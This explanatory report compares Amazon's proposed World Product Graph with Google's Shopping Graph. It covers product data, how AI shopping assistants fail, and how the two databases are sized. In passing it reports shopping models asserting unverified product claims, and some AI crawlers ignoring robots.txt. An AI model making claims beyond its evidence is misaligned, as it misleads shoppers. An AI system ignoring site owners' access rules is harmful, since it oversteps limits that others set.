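# Amazon's World Product Graph and Google's Shopping Graph compared

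## What a product graph is and why AI shopping assistants need one

A product graph is a database that stores products as linked records, with their attributes, sellers and relations to other products. Google has run one, the Shopping Graph, since 2021. Amazon has drafted a plan for another, the World Product Graph, which Reuters revealed in November 2026. Product graphs help people filter and compare goods on a search page. They now also supply facts to chatbots that recommend products and to software that buys them. A missing or incorrect detail in a record can cause a chatbot to give a wrong answer, or the software to place a wrong order, before anyone has looked at the record.

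### Products, listings and links

A product is one distinct item as its maker defines it, such as one model in one size and colour. A listing is one seller's entry for a product, with that seller's price and availability, so one product can have many listings. Google counts a single shade of a Clinique foundation at Sephora's Fifth Avenue store in New York as one listing; the same shade at another retailer would be a second listing. An attribute is a stated property of a product, such as its weight, material or voltage. A product relationship is a link between two products, such as "fits", "replaces" or "is a variant of".

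A hypothetical cordless vacuum cleaner, the V200, uses a replacement filter, the F20. Shop A sells both, shop B sells only the vacuum, and shop C sells only the filter. A product graph would represent these as two products and four listings.

| Record | Kind | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| V200 vacuum, grey | Product | GTIN, 2.6 kg, 21.6 V | |
| F20 filter | Product | GTIN, washable foam | fits the V200 |
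| Listing 1 | Listing | Shop A, $249, in stock | offers the V200 |
| Listing 2 | Listing | Shop B, $229, out of stock | offers the V200 |
| Listing 3 | Listing | Shop A, $24, in stock | offers the F20 |
| Listing 4 | Listing | Shop C, $15, in stock | offers the F20 |

The GTIN, or Global Trade Item Number, is the standard number behind a product's barcode. Shops can label all of these facts on their own web pages using Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for structured data. Its *Product* type has a field for the GTIN, which has 8, 12, 13 or 14 digits, and fields for links between products, so a shop can mark a filter as a consumable or spare part for the vacuum. Price and availability go into a separate "offer", which corresponds to the listing. If the V200 also came in red, the red one would be a separate product with a variant link to a base model, and it would inherit the base model's features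 except where its own record differed.

A graph can also give attribute values their own records. In an example from *AutoPKG* (2026), a framework that builds product graphs automatically, the value "16GB" is one record that many computers share, and the type "desktop computer" determines which attributes its products can have. This lets the software merge different spellings of one value and reject values that make no sense for the type, such as a graphics processor on a vacuum cleaner.

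To find the cheapest in-stock filter that fits a V200, a program can start at the V200, follow the "fits" link back to the F20, look up the F20's listings and find shop C's offer of $15. A list of web pages contains most of the same words and prices but not the connections. If shop C's page gives only the filter's part number, a search for "V200 filter" will miss it. Nothing on the pages of shops A and C establishes that they sell the same filter, either. Whoever builds the graph has to work that out beforehand through product matching, which means deciding whether records from different sources describe the same product.

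Links between products take effort to fill in. *Product Knowledge Graph Embedding for E-commerce* (2019) contrasts them with the plain facts in an ordinary knowledge graph, such as where a person was born. A remote control goes with a television because it is an accessory, but other products belong together for different reasons, and the available data are sparse. Software therefore has to infer many links, for instance by using the rule that products which can replace each other tend to have similar relations. By that rule, another maker's substitute for the F20 probably fits the V200 too, but the inference would be wrong if the substitute were, say, two millimetres too wide.

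### Assistants and agents

A shopping assistant is a chatbot that answers product questions and recommends items. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text. A shopping agent is software that carries out shopping tasks for a user, up to and including placing the order.

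Shopping assistants and agents differ in how far they take a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automatic purchases, has an agent move from recommending an item to shortlisting it, adding it to the cart, going to checkout and buying it. An assistant stops at the earlier steps, but the study's instructions to the agent treated stopping at a recommendation as leaving the task unfinished. The same software may do both jobs, but the consequences of an error differ. A shopper can still notice that a recommended filter is the wrong one, whereas an agent may already have ordered it.

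### From a question to an answer

Say the V200's owner asks an assistant for a washable filter under $20. The assistant interprets the request, retrieves records of products that might suit, removes those that don't meet the requirements and writes the answer. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, divide the job into similar steps and list 19 ways it can fail.

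An AI shopping assistant can misinterpret a request even when its product data are perfect. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a parent who would accept either an SUV or a minivan, and a model that proceeds as if the parent had asked only for an SUV.

Missing data first cause harm at retrieval. A language model with no database to consult has to propose products from memory. To test this kind of recall, Hallak and colleagues asked Llama-70B, an older open model, for up to 40 candidates per request and checked whether the list contained any product that Reddit users had named in reply to the same request. It did for 95.5% of laptop requests, 76.6% of car requests and 57.1% of headphone requests. Recall from memory was therefore uneven between categories, though these figures are not error rates, because a product mentioned on Reddit is not necessarily a good choice. Grounding, which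 means having a language model answer from retrieved records instead of from memory alone, helps with this as long as the records exist. If the graph has no link between the F20 and the V200, a grounded assistant may well tell the owner that nobody sells a filter for that vacuum.

Grounding also changes the kind of mistake that remains. *RPTune* (2026) presents a method for searching shop catalogues with a language model and analyses the method's wrong answers. Only 0.1% of these errors were item numbers that were invalid or not in the catalogue. In 8.1% of the errors across seven merchants, and 27.2% at one of them, the model found the right product in the wrong variant. The recurring errors involved distinctions that were barely present in the catalogue records. The vacuum's owner, for example, might find two filters with the same title and photograph, only one of which fits.

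Shopping assistants need product attributes to narrow down results. If the F20's record lacks the value "washable", the assistant must either exclude a vacuum filter that would have suited the shopper or include one without being able to confirm that it is washable. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for filling such gaps, which arise because a value may appear only in a product's title or picture, not in its structured fields, or may be missing altogether. A missing value is an inconvenience for someone buying a vacuum filter, but it can be dangerous when it concerns allergens in food.

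Stale data also cause errors at the filtering step. If shop C has raised its price to $22 but the record still shows $15, the filter lets through an offer that is over budget. In *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that choose products on the open web, about 70% of failures on price sensitivity were recommendations above the user's budget. Old or mismatched prices are one likely cause, since web prices change often and differ between variants, but a model that fails to apply the budget would produce the same failure.

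A wrong link is worse than a missing one. If the graph records that an older filter, the F10, fits the V200, the assistant can perform every step correctly and still recommend a part that does not fit, with a record that appears to support it. Catching such errors afterwards takes a lot of work. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations for requests that specified a drivetrain or a transmission against government fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 violated it. The other 2,739 remained unresolved or fell into separate classes, because the researchers often could not establish the exact configuration or find evidence for the right market.

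When the assistant writes its answer, it can add claims that no record supports. In *CARTBench* (2026), a benchmark of shopping advice, most core failures were either product claims that went beyond the evidence supplied or leaps from a stated attribute to a promise that the item suits this particular user. Every model in the benchmark made both errors. In *Shopping Companion* (2026), GPT-5, a model from 2025, asserted features it had not confirmed in the product record, such as "pet-safe", in 27 of its 69 failed runs, usually relying on the product's title alone. A fuller record leaves the model fewer gaps to fill with guesses, but it cannot make the model stick to what it has retrieved.

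### Prepared database or live shop pages

An agent can get product data by querying a database prepared in advance or by opening shop pages when a user asks a question. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared the two approaches on identical tasks. The test used four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor or the cheapest console with a given amount of storage. One agent searched an index of text that a crawler, a program that reads websites automatically, had collected from all four shops. Another clicked through the shops' pages. The table gives averages over four language models. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of returned offers that were correct with the share of correct offers that the agent returned.

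| Measure | Prepared index | Shop pages |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 50 seconds | 291 seconds |
| Model cost per task | $0.10 | $0.52 |
| F1, all tasks | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| F1, specific products | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| F1, cheapest offer | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| F1, vague requests | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The browsing agent took an average of 23 steps per task, filling in forms and working through menus, while the other agent sent two to six search queries. The models are more than a year old and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap, but the extra steps still cost money. The last row is the most relevant to product graphs. The index had no advantage on vague requests, which included finding parts compatible with a given product. It held page text but no "fits" links. A graph with such links could plausibly have done better, but this experiment didn't test that.

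Steiner and colleagues also tried two interfaces that let each shop answer an agent's queries itself. These performed nearly as well as the index, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.76 and about a minute per task, but every shop has to build its own interface.

Live pages can be more current than a database record, which is only as current as its last update, but AI search services lose some of this advantage when they reuse saved copies. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted secret codes in web pages on their own servers and then questioned several AI companies' search services about them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages fetched for one user to answer others, so answers could lag behind a change to the page by 30 minutes to a day or more. No service tested read content that appears only after the page has run JavaScript, so all of them would miss a price that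 a shop loads by script, however recently they had fetched the page.

Live reading also depends on the shop's consent every time. In the pilot study *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 merchant sites. The visitors could not read even the home page at 105 of the sites, including 29% of the retail sites. Access alone was not enough, because only 18 of 330 merchants with an online store published enough information for an agent to determine the full cost of a purchase.

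Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may read on a site, while Anthropic's software checks it. Shops can respond with technical blocks, as Amazon did in September 2026 against Meta's assistant Muse and the Grok agent, according to InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* (2026). The law is unsettled, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues recount that in August 2026 US appeals judges set aside a temporary court order that a retailer had won against an agent that shopped from within its users' accounts.

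With a prepared database, the question of a shop's consent comes up earlier, when the database owner collects the data. A shop may send its data willingly, or it may try to keep crawlers out. Once the data is collected, an agent can compare offers from hundreds of shops without contacting any of them, then open a single page to confirm the price before paying. But the agent needs access to the database, which the owner can grant or refuse.

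Google's Shopping Graph is such a database and is in use. Google's 2021 post *Working with merchants to give you more ways to shop* describes it as a real-time dataset of products, sellers, brands, reviews and stock, and the relationships among them. Amazon's World Product Graph is so far a proposal, known from a draft that Amazon calls outdated. It would hold data on virtually every item for sale, whether or not Amazon stocks it, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*.

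## What is known about Amazon's World Product Graph

Almost everything public about the World Product Graph comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon's plan to own the world's product data*, by Greg Bensinger (13 November 2026), which The Jerusalem Post and other outlets reprinted. The story draws on an internal document showing what some Amazon staff proposed, unnamed people familiar with the matter who describe what is going on inside the company, and a statement from Amazon. Only the statement comes officially from Amazon.

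Some of the strongest wording in the story is the news agency's own. The agency opens by calling the project a secret plan to "own the world's product information", and does not present those words as a quotation from the document. It also makes its own predictions about competitors. It says the database could cut into Google's dominance in online search, help Amazon fend off Walmart's growing e-commerce business and, if Amazon carries out the plan in full, draw shoppers away from sites with far less data.

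### What the document contains

Reuters cites both the document and the people it spoke to for the claim that the World Product Graph is meant to cover goods Amazon does not stock, so this claim is better supported than most of the story. However, the two sources are not fully independent if one of those people supplied the document.

The document also justifies the plan by arguing that "Amazon cannot be the go-destination for every shopping mission" if customers have to leave to research "product relationships" on Google, brands' websites and review sites. For example, the owner of the V200 vacuum might go to the manufacturer's website to find out which filter fits, and might then buy the filter there. The document accepts that such answers already exist online, but says that finding them takes "painstaking research" across several sites and forums. Much of what Amazon would add is therefore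 collecting and linking the information.

According to the document, Amazon's own AI search agent also often gives inaccurate information. Amazon would fill the graph with data submitted by brands and retailers and data crawled from other retailers' websites. The document lists Coca-Cola and Bayer among the contributors and mentions a trial with Procter & Gamble.

The project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit, under vice president Robert Tekiela, who did not respond to the agency's request for comment. On its recruitment site, Amazon says the unit builds the systems that run its product catalogue, which process millions of updates. The World Product Graph would therefore begin with the people who already maintain Amazon's product records, and it looks more like an extension of the catalogue than a separate shopping service. However, the project's place in this unit does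 not mean that Amazon's leadership has approved the plan.

The document has a release date of 1 October 2027, less than eleven months after the story appeared. Reuters calls the date aspirational because of the kind of document this is.

### What a PR/FAQ is

The document is a PR/FAQ, short for "press release and frequently asked questions". Amazon staff use this format to propose a new product or service, and they begin by writing the press release that would announce it. Bryar and Carr, former Amazon employees who saw the company introduce the format, describe it in *An insider look at Amazon's culture and processes*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Working Backwards*. The press release takes up less than a page and describes what customers would get. The questions and answers run to five pages at most and include an assessment of how expensive and difficult the product would be to build.

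The writer of a mock press release has to choose a future date on which Amazon might announce the product. The people proposing the project therefore chose 1 October 2027 as a target, and it may not match any schedule the company has adopted. The date is also only for the announcement, so Amazon could start with a small part of the world's goods in the graph and spend years adding the rest.

Writers of these press releases have good reason to describe a large ambition and a serious problem. According to Bryar and Carr, executives who review a press release often ask "so what?", and an idea isn't worth building unless it is meaningfully better than what customers already have. Proposals also compete for money and staff. The complaint that shoppers have to leave Amazon comes from people who were trying to win approval, though it may well be correct.

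A mock press release also describes the future as if it had already arrived, which makes it harder to tell which statements describe Amazon as it is now. The sentence "The only way to find them has been to leave Amazon", about the answers shoppers look for, reads as though someone wrote it on launch day, looking back. Bensinger, who saw the document, reports the agreements with Coca-Cola and Bayer as already made. That is probably right, but neither company responded when the agency asked.

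### From draft to product

A PR/FAQ goes through many rounds of review before anyone builds anything. The person with the idea writes a draft and calls a one-hour meeting, where everyone reads it silently before discussing it. They give general reactions first, then go through the draft line by line, and the most senior people tend to speak last to avoid influencing the others. The writer revises the draft and presents it to executives, who may ask for more changes. Bryar and Carr write that it is not unusual for a team to produce ten or more drafts and meet senior leaders five or more times.

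A PR/FAQ is weak evidence that a product will launch. Amazon staff write and present hundreds of them each year, and most of those written during Bryar and Carr's time at the company never became products. Bryar and Carr regard the low success rate as an advantage, since it costs much less to reject an idea on paper than after software developers have spent months on it. They do not give an exact rate, and their experience predates 2021, so Amazon may approve a different share today.

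If a proposal runs into a problem that Amazon cannot yet solve, its leaders may, instead of rejecting it, wait for the technology to become cheaper, look for a partner or a company to buy, or go ahead despite the risk because the market is large. Bryar and Carr recall that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, often argued in reviews for going ahead when solving a hard problem would "unlock substantial value". That argument could apply to a database of virtually everything on sale.

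A product that launches can still differ from its PR/FAQ. *AWS Lambda turns 10* (2024), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, reproduces a lightly edited PR/FAQ for Lambda, a cloud service that runs customers' code without their having to manage servers. Vogels notes several differences between that text and the service ten years later, including billing by the millisecond and support for functions with 10 gigabytes of memory. A handful of ideas in the text eventually became full features. These changes are fairly modest, and Vogels was marking the anniversary of a success, so Lambda is not a typical case. The World Product Graph could change more. Amazon might, for instance, begin with electronics, where compatibility matters a lot, and leave out furniture and clothing.

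### What people inside Amazon told Reuters

One of the people familiar with the matter told the agency that Amazon is moving staff internally to start the project. This claim, from a single unnamed source, is the most direct evidence in The Jerusalem Post's copy that Amazon is now putting its own resources into the plan. The people also said that Amazon could modify or abandon the project because of financial or other concerns.

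The two claims are compatible, because a company can assign staff to a project and cancel it later. Bryar and Carr advise teams to expect many revisions to a PR/FAQ even after work has formally started. If the account of staff moves is correct, the World Product Graph has got further than most PR/FAQs, many of which lead only to meetings. The document's list of contributors also suggests this. The project is therefore probably more likely to launch than the typical Amazon proposal, few of which do, though outsiders have no good way to estimate how much more likely.

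### Amazon's reply

Amazon told the agency that draft, outdated documents "often paint an incomplete picture" and that the existence of a brainstorming document like this one "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans". It added that it is always working on ideas to make its product catalogue comprehensive, accurate and helpful. InternetUA's summary of the story also reports the company's claim that its shopping assistant's accuracy has already reached 97%.

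The statement does not dispute that the document is genuine or that a project called World Product Graph exists. The word "outdated" could mean that Amazon has dropped the idea, but it would be just as accurate if the team had since written a newer draft with the same aim. A PR/FAQ goes through ten or more drafts, so most versions are soon out of date.

Amazon's description, "brainstorming", is harder to reconcile with the rest of the story. Companies do not usually recruit outside contributors or reassign staff for an idea they are only discussing. But the evidence for the contributors is the draft itself, and the evidence for the staff moves is one person's word, so Amazon's description could still be fair. Amazon also has a reason to play down a plan to collect data from its competitors' websites, just as the draft's writers had a reason to promote it.

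### What Reuters could not determine

The story is open about its gaps. Reuters could not determine:

- whether Amazon will carry out the plan, or when;
- whether 1 October 2027 is a realistic deadline for making it public;
- how Amazon planned to crawl other retailers' websites;
- whether Amazon would need permission to do so in every case.

Amazon may not yet know the answers to the questions about timing, since its leaders can still change or stop the project. The questions about crawling affect how much the graph could contain, because the plan, according to the document, "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites". If many retailers blocked Amazon's crawler and did not send data themselves, the graph could still include their products wherever manufacturers supplied records, but it would lack those retailers' prices and stock levels.

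### Later coverage

Other outlets covered the story within days, mostly by summarising it. Slashdot's *Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data* (2026), posted on 14 November, condenses the Reuters text and reproduces Amazon's statement. InternetUA's article of the same day credits another Ukrainian outlet, which cites Reuters. Both are useful for details of the original story, but neither adds new evidence.

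The summaries differ in how firmly they describe the project. Slashdot says Amazon is "considering" the graph, while InternetUA says the company is developing it. *Amazon is reportedly working on a database for 'virtually every item'* (Chen, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget on 15 November, hedges with "reportedly" in its headline. InternetUA also says that "sources" confirm the staff moves, but Reuters had only one source. All of these articles are based on Bensinger's reporting, though a reader could easily mistake them for separate confirmations.

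*Amazon's World Product Graph* (Ofonagoro, 2026), a TechRepublic article, followed on 23 November. It also takes its facts from Reuters, but adds the interpretation that Amazon has to compete for influence over what people choose as well as for the sale, because independent shopping agents could send customers to any retailer. On this view, Amazon might be willing to help a shopper pick a vacuum cleaner even if they then buy it elsewhere. That goes beyond the passages Reuters quotes, where the concern is that customers will leave Amazon at all. The two aims could coexist, since a shopper who does all their research on Amazon will probably buy there more often, even if they buy some things elsewhere.

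None of this coverage appears to have turned up a second document or a new source, and Amazon does not appear to have added to its statement as of early December 2026.

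## How large each database is and what the figures count

Google's most recent figure for the Shopping Graph, which it gave in May 2026, is more than 60 billion listings. Nobody has reported a size for the World Product Graph, but Amazon says its own catalogue has more than 300 million products. Listings and products are different units, and neither company fully explains how it counts, so the 200-fold difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much larger Google's database is than Amazon's catalogue.

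### The Shopping Graph since 2021

Google counted over 24 billion listings from millions of merchants when it presented the Shopping Graph in May 2021. Its reported count rose to more than 35 billion in 2022 (Rincon, *9 new features and tools for easier shopping on Google*), 45 billion in 2024 (Scott, *Google Shopping’s getting a big transformation*) and more than 50 billion in May 2025 (Google, *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on*). Rincon and Scott were both Google executives. The latest figure comes from Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), which PPC Land (2026) dates to 19 May.

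| Date | Listings | Increase since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | over 24 billion | |
| September 2022 | more than 35 billion | 46% in 16 months |
| October 2024 | 45 billion | 29% in 25 months |
| May 2025 | more than 50 billion | 11% in 7 months |
| May 2026 | over 60 billion | 20% in 12 months |

The total has grown two and a half times in five years, or about 20% a year on average. Google does not appear to have published a larger number by early December 2026. In a LinkedIn post from late September, Heiko Hotz, who works on AI strategy at Google, still gave the total as over 60 billion and called the database the largest shopping graph in the world, without citing a source (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents*).

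Google's figures are mostly minimums that it raises occasionally, so the dates in the table are those of announcements, and the growth may have come earlier. In January 2026, Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* still gave a figure of over 50 billion listings, and Google (2026) used the same number in India on 7 April. Six weeks later the company announced 60 billion. The database had taken about two years to grow from 35 to 45 billion, so it probably did not gain ten billion listings in six weeks. More likely, the total had been rising for months while the published figure stayed the same, though a change in how Google counts could also explain the jump. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Universal Cart, expands UCP and AP2* describes the total as up from 50 billion earlier in the year, which matches the announcements but could mislead readers about the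 pace of growth. Google's posts from 2021, 2024 and 2026 all give the same figure for how often people shop across Google, more than a billion times a day.

### Why listings are not products

A graph can gain listings without gaining products. If a fourth shop, D, began selling the V200 vacuum and the F20 filter, the example graph would grow from four listings to six but still contain two products. In its 2021 post, Google reported that its product catalogue had grown by 70% and its number of merchants by 80% as it removed fees and improved its technology. Some of those merchants presumably brought products that nobody else on Google sold, while others added offers for products already there, but Google did not publish the split.

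The number of distinct products equals the number of listings divided by the average number of listings per product. Google has not published that average, so the values in the left-hand column below are hypothetical.

| Average listings per product | Distinct products in 60 billion listings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 billion |
| 5 | 12 billion |
| 20 | 3 billion |
| 50 | 1.2 billion |
| 200 | 300 million |

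The average number of listings per product could be high, judging by Google's example of a listing, which is one shade of foundation at one branch of Sephora. If Google counts every branch separately, a chain with 500 branches could have 500 listings for a single shade. Handmade goods and shops' own brands lower the average, because often only one shop sells them. The average also depends on how well Google merges duplicate records.

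Even if the average number of listings per product were known, it could be misleading. Suppose 990 products have one listing each and ten popular ones have 1,001 each. The 1,000 products then have 11,000 listings, an average of 11 each, although 99% of them have only one.

Google does not always distinguish products from listings. Its Indian post from April 2026 describes the Shopping Graph as a dataset of "more than 50 billion of the world's products". A month later, the executive Vidhya Srinivasan gave the 60 billion figure as product listings in the English announcement. The Japanese version, *Universal Cart などショッピングをサポートする新たな機能の紹介* (Srinivasan, 2026), uses 製品, "products", instead. "Listings" is the better reading because Google used that word for the same totals in its main English announcements, and the Sephora example comes from a post written to explain what Google counts.

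### What an hourly refresh means

In May 2025 Google added that it refreshes more than 2 billion listings every hour. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* repeated the claim later that year, with "updated" instead of "refreshed". Both words refer to listings already in the database, whose price or availability may have changed. Google does not explain whether the figure includes checks that find a listing unchanged.

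Some news reports have mistaken the figure for growth. Deccan Herald (2026), in a summary it labels as processed with AI and reviewed by its staff, describes the Shopping Graph as "updated with 2 billion new products every hour". At that rate the database would have doubled from 50 billion to 100 billion in 25 hours, but Google took about a year to go from announcing 50 billion to announcing 60 billion. The same summary elsewhere gives the figure correctly, as products "updated hourly". The mistake is easy to make because many reports word the claim loosely. Fibre2Fashion had earlier described the graph as "updated hourly with 1.8 billion listings".

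At 2 billion refreshes an hour, Google would need 30 hours to refresh all 60 billion listings once, assuming it worked through them in turn at an even pace. The same calculation gives 25 hours for 50 billion listings, and about 19 hours for the earlier figures of 35 billion listings and 1.8 billion refreshes an hour. The total has therefore grown much faster than the published refresh rate. But the 30-hour estimate combines a total from May 2026 with a rate that Google last gave in April, when it still put the total at 50 billion. The May announcement contains no refresh rate, and Hotz wrote only of "billions" an hour, so Google may have raised the rate without publishing a new number.

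Google's claim also doesn't imply that every listing is refreshed equally often. It would make sense to check a phone that is on sale more often than a spare part whose price changes once a year. If Google refreshed the same 1.5 billion fast-changing listings every hour, it would have half a billion refreshes an hour left for the other 58.5 billion, and refreshing all of those once would take 117 hours, or nearly five days. When shop C raises the price of its F20 filter from $15 to $22, the new price might reach the Shopping Graph within the hour or only several days later, and both would be consistent with Google's figure.

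### The size of Amazon's catalogue

The figure of "over 300 million products" comes from an Amazon post about personalised recommendations that does not define "product". Amazon could count a shirt in eight colours and six sizes as 48 products, or as one, since shoppers may see it on a single page. The post also does not specify whether the total covers one country's store or all of them.

Amazon's newer statements are less specific. When Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, it offered customers "hundreds of millions of products" from its own store and from other shops through Shop Direct, which shows goods from brands that do not sell on Amazon. Amazon also promised in the announcement price histories for hundreds of millions of products in its own store alone, which fits the older figure. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon retail growth boosted by grocery & AI shopping*, reports that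 Amazon added millions of products in the second quarter of 2026, including more than 700,000 from established brands, but gives no new total. Each million added would increase a base of 300 million by a third of one per cent.

Shop Direct may now be nearly as large as Amazon's own store. PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents* (2026) summarises an October report by The Information on the programme's expansion. The web address of that report includes the figure of 250 million products from rival sites. If the figure is right, Amazon already shows shoppers data on many goods that it does not sell. It cannot safely be added to the 300 million, because the same product could be on sale both at Amazon and at a shop in the programme.

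An internal Amazon planning document obtained by Business Insider gives a far larger number. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon purges billions of product listings* (2025), which summarises Business Insider's report, Amazon wanted to cut its catalogue from an estimated 74 billion entries to under 50 billion. It planned to delete ASINs, the codes it assigns to items, that were inactive, had no stock or had gone years without an update. The selection that customers could buy would keep growing, and Amazon expected to save $36 million in server costs in 2025.

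Shopifreaks calls these entries listings, but several sellers can offer the same item under one ASIN, so an ASIN is closer to a product record than to a listing in Google's sense. The total of 74 billion is almost 250 times the 300 million products that Amazon advertises. Abandoned entries probably explain much of the gap, and separate codes for sizes and colours may explain some of the rest. In the spring of 2025, Amazon's catalogue had more entries than the Shopping Graph had listings. Shoppers gain nothing from records of products that nobody has stocked for years, so a claim to have the largest catalogue means little without a definition of what the catalogue contains.

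### How much "virtually every item" could cover

The only indication of the World Product Graph's size is a Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, that it would hold data on "virtually every item for sale on Earth". The phrase is Reuters' own, so the document's wording may be narrower. The number of records would depend on what Amazon counts as an item.

Variants make the biggest difference to the number of records. A made-to-order laptop with a choice of five processors, four memory sizes, four drives and three screens comes in 240 configurations, and curtains cut to length have no fixed number of versions. Amazon could create a record for each version or store one base model with a list of options. Either method would cover every laptop on sale, but the first would need hundreds of times as many records for some models.

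A used V200 is the same product as a new one, so a database of products would already include it. To include offers as well, Amazon would need a separate listing for each used machine, describing its scratches and worn battery, and would have to remove the listing once the machine sold. Even the product record for an antique chair would be useful for only one sale, and no brand's website would describe the chair.

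A crawler can't collect prices and stock from a hardware shop without a website, so Amazon's graph would lack them even if manufacturers supplied records of everything the shop sells. Amazon could therefore cover nearly every product while missing a large share of the world's listings. Google has the same difficulty with shops that are not online, although its figure includes stock in individual stores where it has the data.

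Only some groceries have a manufacturer to define them as products. A bottle of Coca-Cola has a barcode and a manufacturer that, according to the document, has agreed to contribute data. Loose apples have no such manufacturer, and their price may differ between two branches of one supermarket. A chain with 1,000 branches that each stock the same 30,000 products could produce 30 million listings.

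The plan depends on how brands organise products on their own websites, so "virtually every item" most plausibly means branded goods described online. The exceptions would then be things like antiques and market-stall vegetables. This is an inference from one sentence of the draft, and Amazon could define the scope quite differently.

### Which comparisons are valid

The safest comparison is between the Shopping Graph and its own earlier totals, because Google has used the same unit in its main announcements since 2021. Rounding errors are too small to explain the growth from 24 billion to 60 billion, though an unannounced change in counting method could explain part of it.

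Google probably has data on more distinct products than Amazon sells, although the ratio of 200 to 1 between Google's listings and Amazon's products is not a valid measure of relative size. If the Shopping Graph contained only 300 million distinct products, they would have an average of 200 listings each, which seems high for a database with so many small shops in it. The conclusion is uncertain because Amazon may count a shirt in 48 versions as one product, whereas Google's example treats a single shade of foundation as a separate item. A proper comparison would require Google to publish its number of distinct products, or Amazon to publish how many separate offers its sellers make.

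The sizes of the World Product Graph and the Shopping Graph cannot yet be compared numerically. Like the Shopping Graph, Amazon's planned database would cover products from more than one retailer. If Amazon stored one record per product and left out individual shops' offers, the World Product Graph could cover more products than the Shopping Graph with far fewer than 60 billion records.

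## Where the product data comes from

Merchants and brands send product data to Google and Amazon, and both companies also use software to copy it from websites. Google relies mainly on merchants, who send data to get their goods into Google's results for free. Amazon's own sellers must supply data before they can sell there. Amazon first copied data about goods on other shops' sites, often without asking, and in 2026 it also let those shops send the data themselves. The World Product Graph would use both methods on a much larger scale.

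### What merchants send to Google

Merchant Center is the free service through which shops submit products to Google. A shop usually does this with a product feed, a structured file or data stream in which a seller or brand sends its product data to a platform. Google's product data specification requires seven fields for every entry. Shop C's entry for the F20 filter might look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Shop C's entry |
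|---|---|---|
| id | The shop's own code | C-1042 |
| title | Product name | F20 washable filter |
| description | Text about the product | Foam filter for the V200 vacuum |
| link | Address of the product page | Shop C's F20 page |
| image_link | Address of the main picture | Photograph of the F20 |
| availability | Stock status | in_stock |
| price | Price and currency | 15.00 USD |

Most new products also need a brand name, and Google asks for the GTIN if the manufacturer has assigned one. None of the seven fields is meant for saying which vacuum the filter fits, so a shop that fills in only the minimum leaves that fact in the description. In January 2026 Google announced optional fields for compatible accessories and substitutes, starting with a small group of retailers.

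Google changes the specification every year. Google's *Merchant Center announcements change log* lists the additions for April 2026, which include a daily cutoff time for processing orders and a minimum order value. From 30 September, shops in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area also had to state pickup costs and minimum orders for goods that customers can collect in store. Google wants these figures so it can show accurate total costs. If shop C charged $10 for collection, its $15 filter would cost $25 in total, more than shop A's at $24.

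A shop can upload its product file on a schedule, perhaps once a day, or send each change as it happens through the Merchant API, an interface between the shop's software and Google's. Entries expire after 30 days unless the shop renews them. If the shop changes a price between uploads, Google's copy can be out of date until the next one.

Google looks for errors by comparing the feed with the shop's website. In its vehicle ads, for example, Google disapproves any vehicle whose submitted data do not match its web page. This comparison cannot catch an error that appears in both places, which is likely when a shop generates its feed and its pages from the same records. If those records list the wrong filter for the V200, the mistake will appear in both the feed and the page.

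Some offers do not fit the format. Google's systems support only one subscription price per page, so a wine club that sells monthly and quarterly boxes from one page cannot submit both prices. Google's rules also exclude some goods that are legal to sell. Until late 2025, for instance, shops could not promote melatonin supplements through Google in Germany, France or Spain.

### The merchant's reward

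Google does not pay merchants for their data but gives them free listings, which are entries in its shopping results that link to the merchant's own site. Until 2020, US merchants had to buy ads to appear in Google's Shopping tab. In 2021, after dropping this requirement, Google reported a jump in merchants and products, which suggests that the cost had kept many merchants away, although the pandemic had also pushed a lot of trade online.

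Shops that want a more prominent place can buy Shopping ads, which Google builds from the same Merchant Center data. Advertisers have a reason to keep that data accurate, because they pay for a click even if the shopper then finds the product is out of stock.

Supplying more data can also bring retailers more visitors. Google reports that some retailers had up to 20% higher click-through rates when they showed tailored offers to members of their loyalty programmes. This is a best-case figure from a company that wants retailers to supply the data.

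Google has made supplying data easier as well. In 2021 it introduced a process that let the 1.7 million merchants using Shopify, a company that makes software for online shops, show their products across Google in a few clicks. Merchants can also supply data through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared technical standard, promoted by Google, that agents and shops use to exchange product and checkout data. Courtney Rose, a vice president of Google Ads, says in Retail TouchPoints' *How Google Ads Maintains the Key Product Data* (2026) that UCP lets merchants give Google "even more of their structured data", and that this could lead to real-time stock information.

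### Markup, crawling, manufacturers and reviews

Product markup is the Schema.org labelling that shops add to their pages. Google's crawler reads it on each visit, and Google can use it to correct a price or stock status that the shop has not updated in Merchant Center. Google can also use markup to add products from shops that have never sent a feed. The data is only as current as the crawler's last visit, and it can be wrong, for example if a shop's page template gives every variant the price of the first one.

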